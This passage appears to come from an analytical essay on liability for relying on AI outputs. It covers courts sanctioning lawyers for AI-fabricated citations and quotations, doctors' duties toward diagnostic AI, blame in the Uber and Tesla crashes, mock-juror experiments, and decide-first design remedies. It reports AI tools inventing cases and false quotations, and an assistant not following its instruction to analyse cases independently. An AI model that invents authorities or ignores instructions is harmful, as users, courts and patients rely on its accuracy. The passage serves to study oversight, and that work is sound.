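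The lawyer's own weak review was not worth doing before, but it now prevents an expected loss of 0.17 × 0.05 × $50,000 = $425. The benefit would probably be greater in practice, because the lawyer also knows from the letter where to look. Ignoring visible contrary evidence is therefore much harder to defend than failing to look for an error the lawyer had no reason to suspect.

A warning from somebody else can have the same effect. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025), a barrister in a homelessness claim had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI to find them, and the English High Court could not establish where they had come from. The council's lawyer wrote to Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in charge, to say that he could not find the cases, and wrote again two weeks later to say that they did not exist. Amadigwe asked the barrister for copies but never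 received any. He then approved her draft reply, which called the problem "cosmetic errors".

Amadigwe's office did not normally verify the cases that barristers cited, and it had not occurred to him that a barrister might cite cases that did not exist. But the court held that the letters had put him on notice and that he had not done enough, and it referred him to his regulator. It found no fault with the paralegal, who had passed everything on and asked repeatedly for the copies.

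### A hundred outputs a day

Checks that are each worth doing can add up to more than a person has time for. Suppose a professional receives 100 outputs a day and can check each in three minutes. At $200 an hour, a check costs $10, so it is worth doing if it prevents an expected loss of $600, as in the first example. But checking all 100 outputs would take five hours. A professional whose other duties leave only one hour for checking can check 20, and is not careless just because the other 80 go unchecked.

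It matters which 80 outputs go unchecked. If 20 of the outputs each have an 8% chance of being wrong and the rest each have a 0.5% chance, the average is still 2%. Checking those 20 takes an hour and covers 1.6 of the two errors expected that day. Checking the other 80 would take four more hours and cover only 0.4. A user who checked 20 at random, or the first 20, would spend the same hour but could expect to cover far fewer errors.

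The other four hours of checking would cost $800 and prevent an expected loss of $12,000, although the loss figure is probably too high because people tend to catch less as the hours go by. By the formula, it is still worth hiring someone to check the remaining outputs, but that decision belongs to whoever sets the workload.

### Invented citations

Some outputs are so easy to check that courts require users to check every one. The best-documented examples are legal citations, which AI tools sometimes invent. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin lists more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide that involve material fabricated by AI. Most of them concern people representing themselves. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed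 cases in October 2026. These counts include only fabrications that somebody noticed and do not show how often AI tools invent cases.

A lawyer can usually find out in a few minutes whether a case exists, so d is close to 1. If looking it up costs $25 and a false citation would do $10,000 of harm, the lawyer should check unless fewer than one in 400 of the tool's citations are false. In a claim the High Court considered alongside *Ayinde*, a client had used public AI tools and other online sources to research his £89.4 million case against a bank, and his solicitor put the results before the court without verifying them. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was reading the papers.

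Sharp held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check it against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' public database of judgments, before relying on it. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on AI research done by someone else, just as they would be responsible for a trainee's work. An English tribunal had suggested reducing the risk by telling the tool not to answer when unsure, but the High Court did not think this made a material difference.

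American courts have reached similar conclusions. In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (Edmon, 2025), a California appeal court considered an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. The lawyer had used ChatGPT and three other chatbots, and said he had not known that they could invent legal authority. The court fined him $10,000 anyway, holding that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation before filing it. The opposing lawyers, who had good reason to look for weaknesses in the brief, apparently did not notice the fabrications until the court raised them.

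Confirming that a case exists is no longer enough. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit observed that AI tools now often attribute false quotations to real cases (Elrod, 2026). Looking up the case number won't catch these. A lawyer has to search the judgment for the quoted words, and has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. The brief in *Fletcher* contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The court fined the lawyer who wrote it $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lower if she had been more forthcoming.

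The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how a lawyer can work hard on a brief and still miss such errors. Steven Howe, a lawyer appointed at public expense for a criminal appeal, had a staff member upload documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. He spent six hours adding to the draft it produced. Every authority in his brief was real, but three quotations were false. The brief also said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld it. Howe had never been disciplined in 40 years of practice. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal.

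Howe spent his six hours improving the draft, which did little to reveal whether the quotations were genuine. A court should therefore ask what a user's check could have caught, as well as how long it took. The Sixth Circuit also held that lawyers must verify the output of tools from trusted legal publishers. This fits the formula, because a good reputation may lower p, but Howe had no evidence that p was low enough to justify not reading the cases.

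Lack of time to check can reduce the penalty without excusing the breach. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities, but fined only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility for its errors.

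In these decisions, the courts enforced duties that lawyers owe to the court. A client who sued for negligence would also have to prove a loss, which may be difficult. In *Noland*, the client's arguments failed on their merits, so she would probably have lost the appeal even if her lawyer had read the cases. But the decisions are strong evidence of what a competent lawyer now does. The Fifth Circuit considered a special rule on AI in 2024 and decided that its existing rules were enough, because lawyers already had to make sure their filings were accurate.

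### Findings that no one can see

Tumours that only an AI system can detect are at the other extreme. Htin treats the burden of verifying them as almost infinite, but it may be more accurate to set d close to zero. A radiologist can look at the image again in a few seconds, but she cannot tell from it whether the system is right. With d that low, the formula does not require her to look again, however serious the disease is.

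She may still owe the patient a different check, because when a disease is rare, most positive findings can be false, as most drug alerts can be. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 90% of cancers but is also positive for 9% of healthy women. If a system that found invisible tumours performed equally well, and 1% of the women had cancer, about 91% of its positive findings would be wrong. It would plainly be careless to operate because of one positive finding without a further test, such as a different kind of scan.

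The same system's all-clears would be wrong only about once in 900 cases. Giving every woman it cleared another scan would be expensive and would cause more false alarms. So even when nobody can verify a system's findings by eye, a doctor may have to confirm every positive result but be entitled to accept most of the negative ones.

When no further test exists, or the only one is too dangerous, the user has to take care in deciding whether to use the system at all. Researchers can follow thousands of patients to learn how often the system's findings are correct, even when a doctor cannot see a particular finding or confirm it. Berz, writing about English law, argues that a doctor who relies on a system endorsed by a body such as NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England, is at first sight acting reasonably. That protection weakens if the doctor uses the system for something it was not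 designed for, or on a group of patients for whom nobody has validated it.

Berz gives the example of a doctor who orders no further investigation because an AI tool did not flag a brain tumour. Relying on the tool could be negligent if the patient's symptoms or laboratory results pointed to a tumour. When the consequences are grave, Berz thinks the lack of a discernible reason for the tool's output may itself oblige the doctor to investigate further. But a doctor can reasonably act on an output that nobody can explain if an examination or another test independently confirms it.

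### Where the formula fails

Users often lack a reliable error rate to put into the formula. Makers measure accuracy on test data that may not resemble the user's cases. Berz cites a study in which machine-learning models for hospitals failed to detect up to two-thirds of critical injuries. In the contract example, if the lawyer knew only that the error rate was between 0.1% and 5%, the benefit of a $100 review would be anywhere from $30 to $1,500. Berz concludes that the economic approach cannot be applied when nobody can estimate the risk in the individual case. That is true of many diagnostic tools, but checking a legal citation is so quick and effective that it is worthwhile at almost any plausible error rate.

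Some harms are also hard to value in money. Farris, the defendant in the Sixth Circuit case, had to wait longer for a decision on his prison sentence. Judges also have to be able to trust what lawyers say about the law, and even one false citation damages that trust. In *Ayinde*, the barrister argued that the legal principles in her document were sound even though the cases were not, and her side compared this to a tin with the wrong label but the right contents. That argument would have had merit if the only loss were the effect on the result, but the High Court replied that it missed the point entirely.

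A further objection is that users owe care to individuals, not to an average. Suppose a diagnostic tool is wrong for 21% of patients in a minority that makes up 5% of the total, and for 1% of all other patients. Its overall error rate is 2%. A doctor who applied that figure to a patient from the minority would underestimate the risk about tenfold.

Using the right figure for each group would solve part of this problem. Berz adds that a doctor who knows the tool performs worse for the patient's group may also have to tell the patient. But even with perfect figures, a hospital could find that the tool's benefits to most patients outweighed the harm to a few. Berz objects to sacrificing the few and argues that the standard of care should protect each patient's rights. This resembles the corrective-justice objection to the Hand formula.

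### Declining to follow a better system

It may seem careless for a doctor ever to override a more accurate tool. Suppose the tool is right 95% of the time and the doctor 85%, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in 18.5% of cases, with the tool right in 14.25% of all cases and the doctor in 4.25%. A doctor who overrode the tool in every disagreement would therefore be right in only about 23% of them.

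But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious. If q is the chance that the tool is wrong, given everything the doctor knows, overriding it is worthwhile when

q > M / (L + M)

where L is now the loss from following a wrong output and M is still the loss from overriding a right one. Suppose that missing a tumour is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan. If the tool sees no tumour but the doctor suspects one, she should order the scan whenever the tool has more than a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of being wrong. A 23% chance is ample. If the tool suspects a tumour and she does not, she should cancel the scan only if she is more than 91% sure that the tool is wrong. In this example, the safer choice is to order the scan whichever of them suspects the tumour.

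Berz concludes that, under English law, a system's better statistics cannot by themselves create a duty for a doctor to defer to it, even if it outperforms the average doctor. The analysis covers diagnostic machine learning and excludes chatbots. English courts apply the test from the 1957 case *Bolam*, under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. In *Bolitho* (1997), the judges added that this opinion must have a logical basis.

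Berz's main reason is that average performance says too little about the case at hand. The doctor rarely knows how likely the tool is to be wrong about this patient. Nor does a tool that beats the average doctor necessarily beat this one. Berz would therefore recognise a duty to use a tool only if it meets three conditions:

- A regulator has approved it.
- A body such as NICE has endorsed it for the purpose.
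- The doctor has enough information about its intended scope, training data and limitations.

A doctor who then did not use the tool would have to explain why. A good reason might be that the tool was unavailable, that the patient was outside the group it was designed for, or that the patient refused, but general unease about AI would not be enough.

Berz adds that a doctor has a duty to follow a particular output only if the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the tool produced it. Even then, overriding the output is not automatically negligent, but the doctor needs a clinical reason. Recording the reason is wise, since courts may draw an unfavourable inference if records the doctor had a duty to keep are missing.

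Others expect that doctors could be liable for not using AI. In a 2019 article quoted by Berz, Froomkin and colleagues predicted that malpractice law would require the use of machines in certain areas of diagnosis once the machines were demonstrably better than doctors. *The new malpractice frontier* (Medical Economics, 2025) quotes Deepika Srivastava, an executive at the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, who says that "not using AI could be seen as negligent" but that relying on it too heavily may be considered careless.

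This view has some legal support. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US courts, moved away from judging doctors strictly by what their colleagues usually do. A doctor might therefore be negligent for ignoring a clearly better tool even if most colleagues ignored it too. English judges can reach a similar result through *Bolitho*. Berz acknowledges that English courts have already questioned doctors' failure to use available diagnostic technology when the risk was small but the possible harm was serious.

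Berz asks whether the tool is better than the particular doctor, which is an odd question under an objective standard of care unless that doctor is unusually skilled. The doctor's ability matters more for causation.

The demand for an explanation may also be too strict. Doctors can properly prescribe a drug without knowing the details of its trials because they know it met clear standards of safety and effectiveness. Berz replies that AI tools do not yet have to meet comparable standards. That is a good reason for caution now, but it would be a much weaker one if large trials showed that a tool saved lives. Explanations can also mislead, as CORA's citations may have done in the skin-disease experiment, and Berz accepts that explanations and confidence scores do not always help.

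The two sides are closer than they appear. Berz accepts that once doctors generally regard a tool as reliable for a given purpose, the ordinary *Bolam* test will apply, and a doctor who departs from the tool's output will have to justify doing so. The law professor David Simon told Medical Economics that AI is very likely to change the standard of care, but gradually and in certain subspecialties first. In October 2025, Srivastava knew of no documented US malpractice case in which AI was central to the claim, so American courts had had little opportunity to rule on the question.

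When they do, they will have to consider doctors whose employers have not bought the tool. A small rural practice may be unable to afford a system that every large hospital uses. Berz would accept unavailability as a reason for not using the system, but the doctor might still have to refer the patient to a hospital that has it.

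## Who gets blamed: investigators, courts and jurors

Courts have decided so few cases about doctors and AI that the evidence on who gets blamed comes mostly from car crashes and experiments with mock jurors. Much of it concerns the common worry that the person nearest to an automated system will be blamed for weaknesses other people built into it.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to reduce the force that reaches the people inside. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can protect a complex automated system in a similar way. When the system fails, the operator takes the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over the system, whose reputation is preserved. Elish thought this could happen by accident or on purpose.

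One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. But they had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error.

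Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but claims they received more blame than their control over the plant justified. This is hard to test because there is no agreed measure of blame or control. Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, calls her evidence anecdotal. Her claim is easier to assess for a single accident, if investigators have recorded both what the operator did and what other people had decided beforehand.

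### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish opened her paper with such an accident. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber employed the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. A television show was streaming from her account throughout the drive. In roughly the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final look lasted about five seconds and ended one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact.

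The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The average takeover time in published studies, 2.72 seconds, is within that range, so an attentive driver would probably have avoided her or at least hit her at a lower speed.

Uber had made several decisions that left Vasquez as the last safeguard:

- Its software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because it did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.
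- When the software recognised an emergency, it waited one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. It then did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it not to do so if a crash was no longer avoidable.
- Uber had switched off Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during automated driving, to avoid interference between the two systems. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the rest.
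- About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency; Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. US law bars the board's reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so lawyers who wanted a jury to hear about Uber's decisions would have to prove them with other evidence.

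Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. That charge carried at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*. If she completes probation, the court may reclassify the conviction as a misdemeanour.

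The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If that is true, her work for Uber distracted her, which would shift some of the blame to the company. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide between the two accounts.

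Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only partly fits Vasquez. She could not change the software or bring back the second crew member, but she controlled where she looked, and she looked away for about a third of the drive. Holding her responsible for that is hard to call a mistake. The idea fits the punishment better, because the criminal case ended with one conviction although the NTSB had also found serious failings by the company.

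Some drivers do not fit the idea at all. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* covers a Texas driver who crashed into a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that he had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot.

### The Benavides verdict

A criminal court convicts or acquits each defendant, but a civil jury can divide the fault between them. The Benavides jury did so in a case where the driver was as obviously distracted as Vasquez.

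On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla in August 2025, which leaves 67% for McGee.

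The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, although it assigned Tesla only 33% of the blame. About $200 million of the award was punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, and the jury imposed them on Tesla alone. The other $43 million or so was compensation. If this was Tesla's 33% share, the jury valued the whole harm at about $130 million and held McGee responsible for about $87 million of it.

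McGee owed a driver's full duty of care, even though the jury assigned him only two-thirds of the fault. It could assign him a share only if he had breached that duty, and Tesla's failings did not excuse him. The percentages divide the loss among the parties at fault, so McGee's share might have been smaller for the same driving if the jury had also blamed someone else. Tesla's 33% share therefore doesn't reduce how carefully a later driver has to watch the road.

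Another jury could divide the fault differently on similar facts, because a verdict binds only the parties to the case. An appeals court's ruling on the law can bind later courts, so Tesla's appeal may matter more to other drivers and manufacturers than the verdict.

In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, as reported in 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The appeal was still pending in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla. It asked the court to throw out the verdict, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The attorneys general argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and that the trial court should have applied a limit in Florida law. Three times Tesla's $43 million in compensation would be about $129 million. The cut would not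 change the division of fault between Tesla and McGee.

Tesla settled at least two other fatal cases in 2026. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) covers the death of Johna Story, who got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around an earlier crash. A Tesla using the company's more advanced driver-assistance system hit her. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* covers a driver who died when his Model S, on Autopilot, hit a fire truck parked across a California highway. Tesla settled that case less than two months before the trial date. The terms of both settlements remain private.

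A settlement sets no precedent, because no court decides who was at fault. Tesla's settlements, for undisclosed sums, do not show that it expected to lose, since a company may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Settlements also make the remaining verdicts a poor sample of all disputes, because the parties choose which cases reach a jury.

The fire truck case produced one ruling of some use to other claimants. The judge let the family's misrepresentation claims go ahead and called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". He did not find that the name had misled this driver, who had generally kept contact with the steering wheel during the 12 minutes before the crash.

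### Fumble bias

Avery used experiments to test whether people blame the human too readily in handoffs, where a machine passes control or information to a person who then has to act on it. He defines "fumble bias" as a tendency to put most of the fault on the recipient, even when that person was badly placed to succeed. All his participants were US citizens eligible for jury service.

In the first experiment, 30 people read 16 short accident reports. In each, an AI that was driving told the human driver to take over, and a crash followed. Avery varied how often the driver got to practise, how difficult the situation was and how long after the handoff the crash happened. Participants rated fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 for equal fault. The average rating was 12.5, and every report averaged below 28. Other groups blamed the driver about as heavily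 when the alternative was the AI's developers or the company that created it.

People who read the same reports also gave Avery much the same answer whether the question was about fault, blame, legal liability or proximate cause (a cause close enough to the harm to justify liability). This suggests that jurors may not distinguish between these ideas as the law expects.

Avery's second experiment concerned bail, the money a defendant has to put up to stay out of jail before trial. In the scenario, an AI recommended $40,000 when $5,000 would have been more usual, and the judge followed the recommendation. The defendant could not pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped. Researchers later concluded that racial bias might have affected the decision. For half the participants, Avery replaced the AI with a human expert who gave the same advice.

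In a follow-up, he told some participants about research showing that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. The table gives the average score for each comparison, and a lower score means more fault for the recipient.

| Who might be at fault | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or AI | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver or the AI's developers | 30 | 12.5 |
| Driver or the company that created the AI | 30 | 15.4 |
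| Judge or AI | 65 | 37.6 |
| Judge or human expert | 65 | 46.8 |
| Judge or AI, follow-up without the research | 40 | 38.3 |
| Judge or AI, follow-up with the research | 40 | 49.4 |

The comparison between the AI and the human expert is the best evidence for a bias. The judge did exactly the same thing in both versions, but participants blamed the judge significantly more when the advice came from an AI. Avery argues that people look for a person to blame because they do not regard a machine as capable of moral wrongdoing. Participants rated the AI's moral capacity far below that of either human, and they tended to assign more fault to whoever they thought had more moral capacity. But that correlation was weak, and it does not show that one judgment caused the other.

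The car experiment is harder to interpret. It had no version in which one human driver handed over to another. In some of the reports, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, so blaming the driver for those crashes seems reasonable. There is also no reason to treat 50 as the correct answer, since the law might well put most of the fault on a driver or judge who had the final say.

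The effect of explaining the research is encouraging, but Avery's participants read an explicit statement that handoffs set people up for failure, and some may have given the answer it seemed to call for. In a real trial, the other side's lawyer would call an expert to dispute that statement.

### Mock jurors and radiologists

Avery's participants blamed people for following a machine or for struggling after it handed over control. A radiologist can also be blamed for disagreeing with a machine. In a study by Michael Bruno and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, an AI system correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage.

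*When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions of the case. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the flag and then again with it. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for this 22-point gap is roughly 11 to 33 points.

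The way the radiologist worked affected the verdict, even though the error and the injury were the same. Reading twice was still not a safe defence, because a small majority found against the radiologist. In the second version, the radiologist took another look at the scan and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The study cannot show which of these differences influenced the jurors.

Reading the image without the AI first could well protect patients from a radiologist who would otherwise copy the AI's mistakes. It did not help this patient, because the AI was right and the radiologist stuck with the wrong reading after seeing its flag. Jurors who treat two readings as a sign of care may therefore be crediting effort that did not address the error, just as a court might have credited the lawyer who spent six hours improving a brief without checking its quotations.

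In the AJMC interview *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), researcher Michael Bernstein said that reading every scan twice takes longer but is likely to reduce liability when the radiologist misses something. He left it to each practice to decide whether the extra time was worth it.

In an earlier experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, participants were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing a bleed or a cancer when the AI had caught it than when the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient when they knew how often the AI was wrong. Bernstein suspects that people otherwise think AI is more accurate than it is.

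### The pressure to agree

These results give radiologists a reason to agree with the AI whatever they think of the scan. If they dismiss a flag and are wrong, the flag becomes strong evidence against them. If they follow a false flag, the patient usually gets an unnecessary scan or biopsy, which is much less likely to lead to a large lawsuit. If the AI flags nothing and the radiologist wrongly agrees, the radiologist can expect some sympathy from a jury. Grayson Baird, another of the researchers, has said that radiologists already face growing pressure not to disagree with the AI. Those who give in may be protecting themselves, like the doctors who avoid prescribing against a risk score.

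Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on both experiments, says in AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) that software companies usually have little exposure in malpractice cases, which leaves "individual practitioners in hospitals holding the bag". This is close to what Elish feared, although patients can sometimes hold the hospital liable too.

### Hindsight bias

Everybody in these experiments knew the story had ended badly. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was more predictable than it was. This bias can make a reasonable decision look careless, because jurors judge the decision with information that the person who made it did not have.

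Both groups of mock jurors knew about the brain damage, so hindsight cannot easily explain the 22-point gap between them, but it may have raised both figures. To measure this effect, researchers would have to give people the same facts without the outcome and ask what the radiologist should have done.

An AI flag probably makes the problem worse. The radiologist may have seen a dozen flags that day, eleven of them false, but once jurors know there was a bleed, the one correct flag looks like a clear warning that the radiologist ignored. Telling jurors the tool's error rate shows them some of the uncertainty the radiologist faced, which may be one reason it made them more lenient.

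People also judge the same conduct more harshly when it happens to cause harm. About 23 minutes before the Tempe crash, on the same section of road, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. That was much more dangerous than the five-second look that ended with Herzberg's death, but it hurt nobody. If the drive had finished safely, Uber would probably never have watched the video.

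### How much the experiments can tell us

Participants in all of these studies read a short scenario and answered alone, whereas jurors in real trials hear witnesses and experts for days, receive instructions on the law and have to reach a verdict together. Avery's groups were also small, and public opinion about AI is changing so quickly that results from even a few years ago may be out of date.

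The Benavides jury assigned Tesla 33 percent of the fault, far more than the roughly 15 points out of 100 that Avery's participants gave the company that created the AI. The figures are not strictly comparable, because Autopilot had not prompted McGee to take over and the jury heard evidence about Tesla's own conduct. One verdict also proves little about juries in general, but it shows that jurors can blame the manufacturer as well as a distracted driver when someone presents the case against the company in detail.

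The experiments are more reliable for comparing scenarios than for predicting verdicts. Because participants were randomly assigned, the radiologist's second reading of the scan probably caused the fall in blame among them. But the experiments don't establish that a radiologist who reads once would lose three cases in four.

### Does blaming users make them careful?

Even if people blame users too much, the blame might do some good. A driver who expects to be blamed for a crash has a reason to put the phone away, and excusing drivers because the car was badly designed would weaken that reason. This argument is strongest for deliberate choices such as Vasquez's and McGee's, and weaker for a wandering mind, because a threat cannot stop a lapse that the driver has not noticed.

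The threat of punishment has limits even for deliberate choices. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it identified 18 drivers who had broken the rule, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Vasquez looked at a phone anyway. Uber seldom checked videos of its drivers unless somebody had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed hers, so she had little reason to expect to be caught. Drivers of partly automated cars also risk their own lives when they look away. If that danger does not keep their eyes on the road, the more distant prospect of a lawsuit may not add much.

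If jurors punish radiologists for disagreeing with AI, radiologists will disagree less often, including when they are right.

The more blame jurors put on the user, the less the manufacturer pays. Suppose a better driver monitoring system would cost a carmaker $50 million and prevent $100 million of harm. Under the Hand formula, the carmaker ought to install it. But if juries would put only 33% of the fault on a carmaker that left it out, the carmaker would pay $33 million in compensation instead of $50 million for the system, saving $17 million. Punitive damages can remove that saving. This is the best answer to the attorneys general who want to limit them, although it does not show that $200 million was the right amount.

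Avery summarises another way to make both sides careful, proposed by Steven Shavell. It would impose strict liability for accidents involving autonomous vehicles, with the payment going to the state. Victims would still need insurance or some other source of compensation.

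## What deployers and makers can do to make careful use possible

Long before an injury leads to a lawsuit, a hospital has decided how many scans its radiologists read in an hour, and a carmaker has decided how long a driver can look away before an alert sounds. Makers and deployers (the organisations that put AI tools into use) can usually learn far more than any single user about which errors people miss, and they can change the conditions for everyone at once. So there is a good case for holding whoever sets the conditions responsible for whether ordinary people can be careful under them. Htin borrows the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea that liability should rest on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the least expense. A developer can build warning signals into a tool once, which costs less than leaving every customer to work out how to supervise it.

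One objection to holding makers liable is that a driver who expects the carmaker to pay has less reason to put the phone down. There is some evidence that being answerable makes people more careful. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka's group in which participants made fewer commission and omission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy than when they were accountable only for tracking a target, which was one part of the job, or for nothing.

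That result also supports the other side, because employers usually decide what their staff answer for. A hospital that judges radiologists by scans per hour makes them accountable for the wrong thing. Jovchevski and colleagues add that some organisations require a long justification from staff who depart from the tool's advice, but none from those who follow it. Removing that imbalance would take an employer almost no time or money. Most other remedies take more, and some do not work very well.

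### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by making them wait or record their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an experiment with 199 people. The designs reduced overreliance significantly compared with only showing an explanation.

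A larger effect appeared among trainee teachers in China. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 of them to three groups. One group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing the AI's recommendation, one saw the recommendation first, and one had no AI. The first two groups each worked through 12 classroom scenarios, and the AI's advice was wrong in six.

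| | Decided first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer when the advice was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the wrong advice completely | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Right answer when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |

When the advice was wrong, trainees who decided before seeing it did about as well as those without AI, while those who saw it first did significantly worse. Deciding first seems to have removed most of the harm. The small loss when the advice was right could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a loss of about ten points.

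Half of the advice in this experiment was wrong, which matters a great deal for anyone deciding whether to copy the design. If the tool is right in a share r of cases, the overall gain from deciding first, in percentage points, is

16.2(1 − r) − 1.0r

The net effect is positive if the tool is right less than about 94% of the time. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, the gain and the loss nearly cancel out. Even if the one-point loss were not real, the gain would be only 0.8 points. That could still be worth having where a wrong answer kills someone, but an employer should not expect a 16-point improvement.

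Results from physicians fit this calculation. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of working with a GPT-4 assistant in a trial with 70 US physicians. Those who consulted it from the start scored 85% on difficult written cases, and those who first answered alone scored 82%. The difference was not significant, and both groups beat the 75% scored by physicians using conventional resources. But on the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, physicians who had the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

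Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, and their assistant was generally good, so physicians had less to gain from protection against its mistakes. Deciding first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, about 9%, though this difference was not significant either. Without the six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and significant. The assistant's second opinion may also have been less independent than it looked, because the transcripts suggest that the assistant did not always follow its instruction to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer.

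Other forcing designs have had mixed results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) notes that they can also make people rely less on correct advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had likewise found that people who enjoy such thinking benefited more, and an employer cannot assume that all staff do. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

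Making people decide before they see the tool's answer is most justified when the tool is often wrong, its errors are serious, and a minute's delay does no harm. It is hard to justify for a tool that is nearly always right, and it is no use to a driver with two seconds to act.

### Explanations that help people agree

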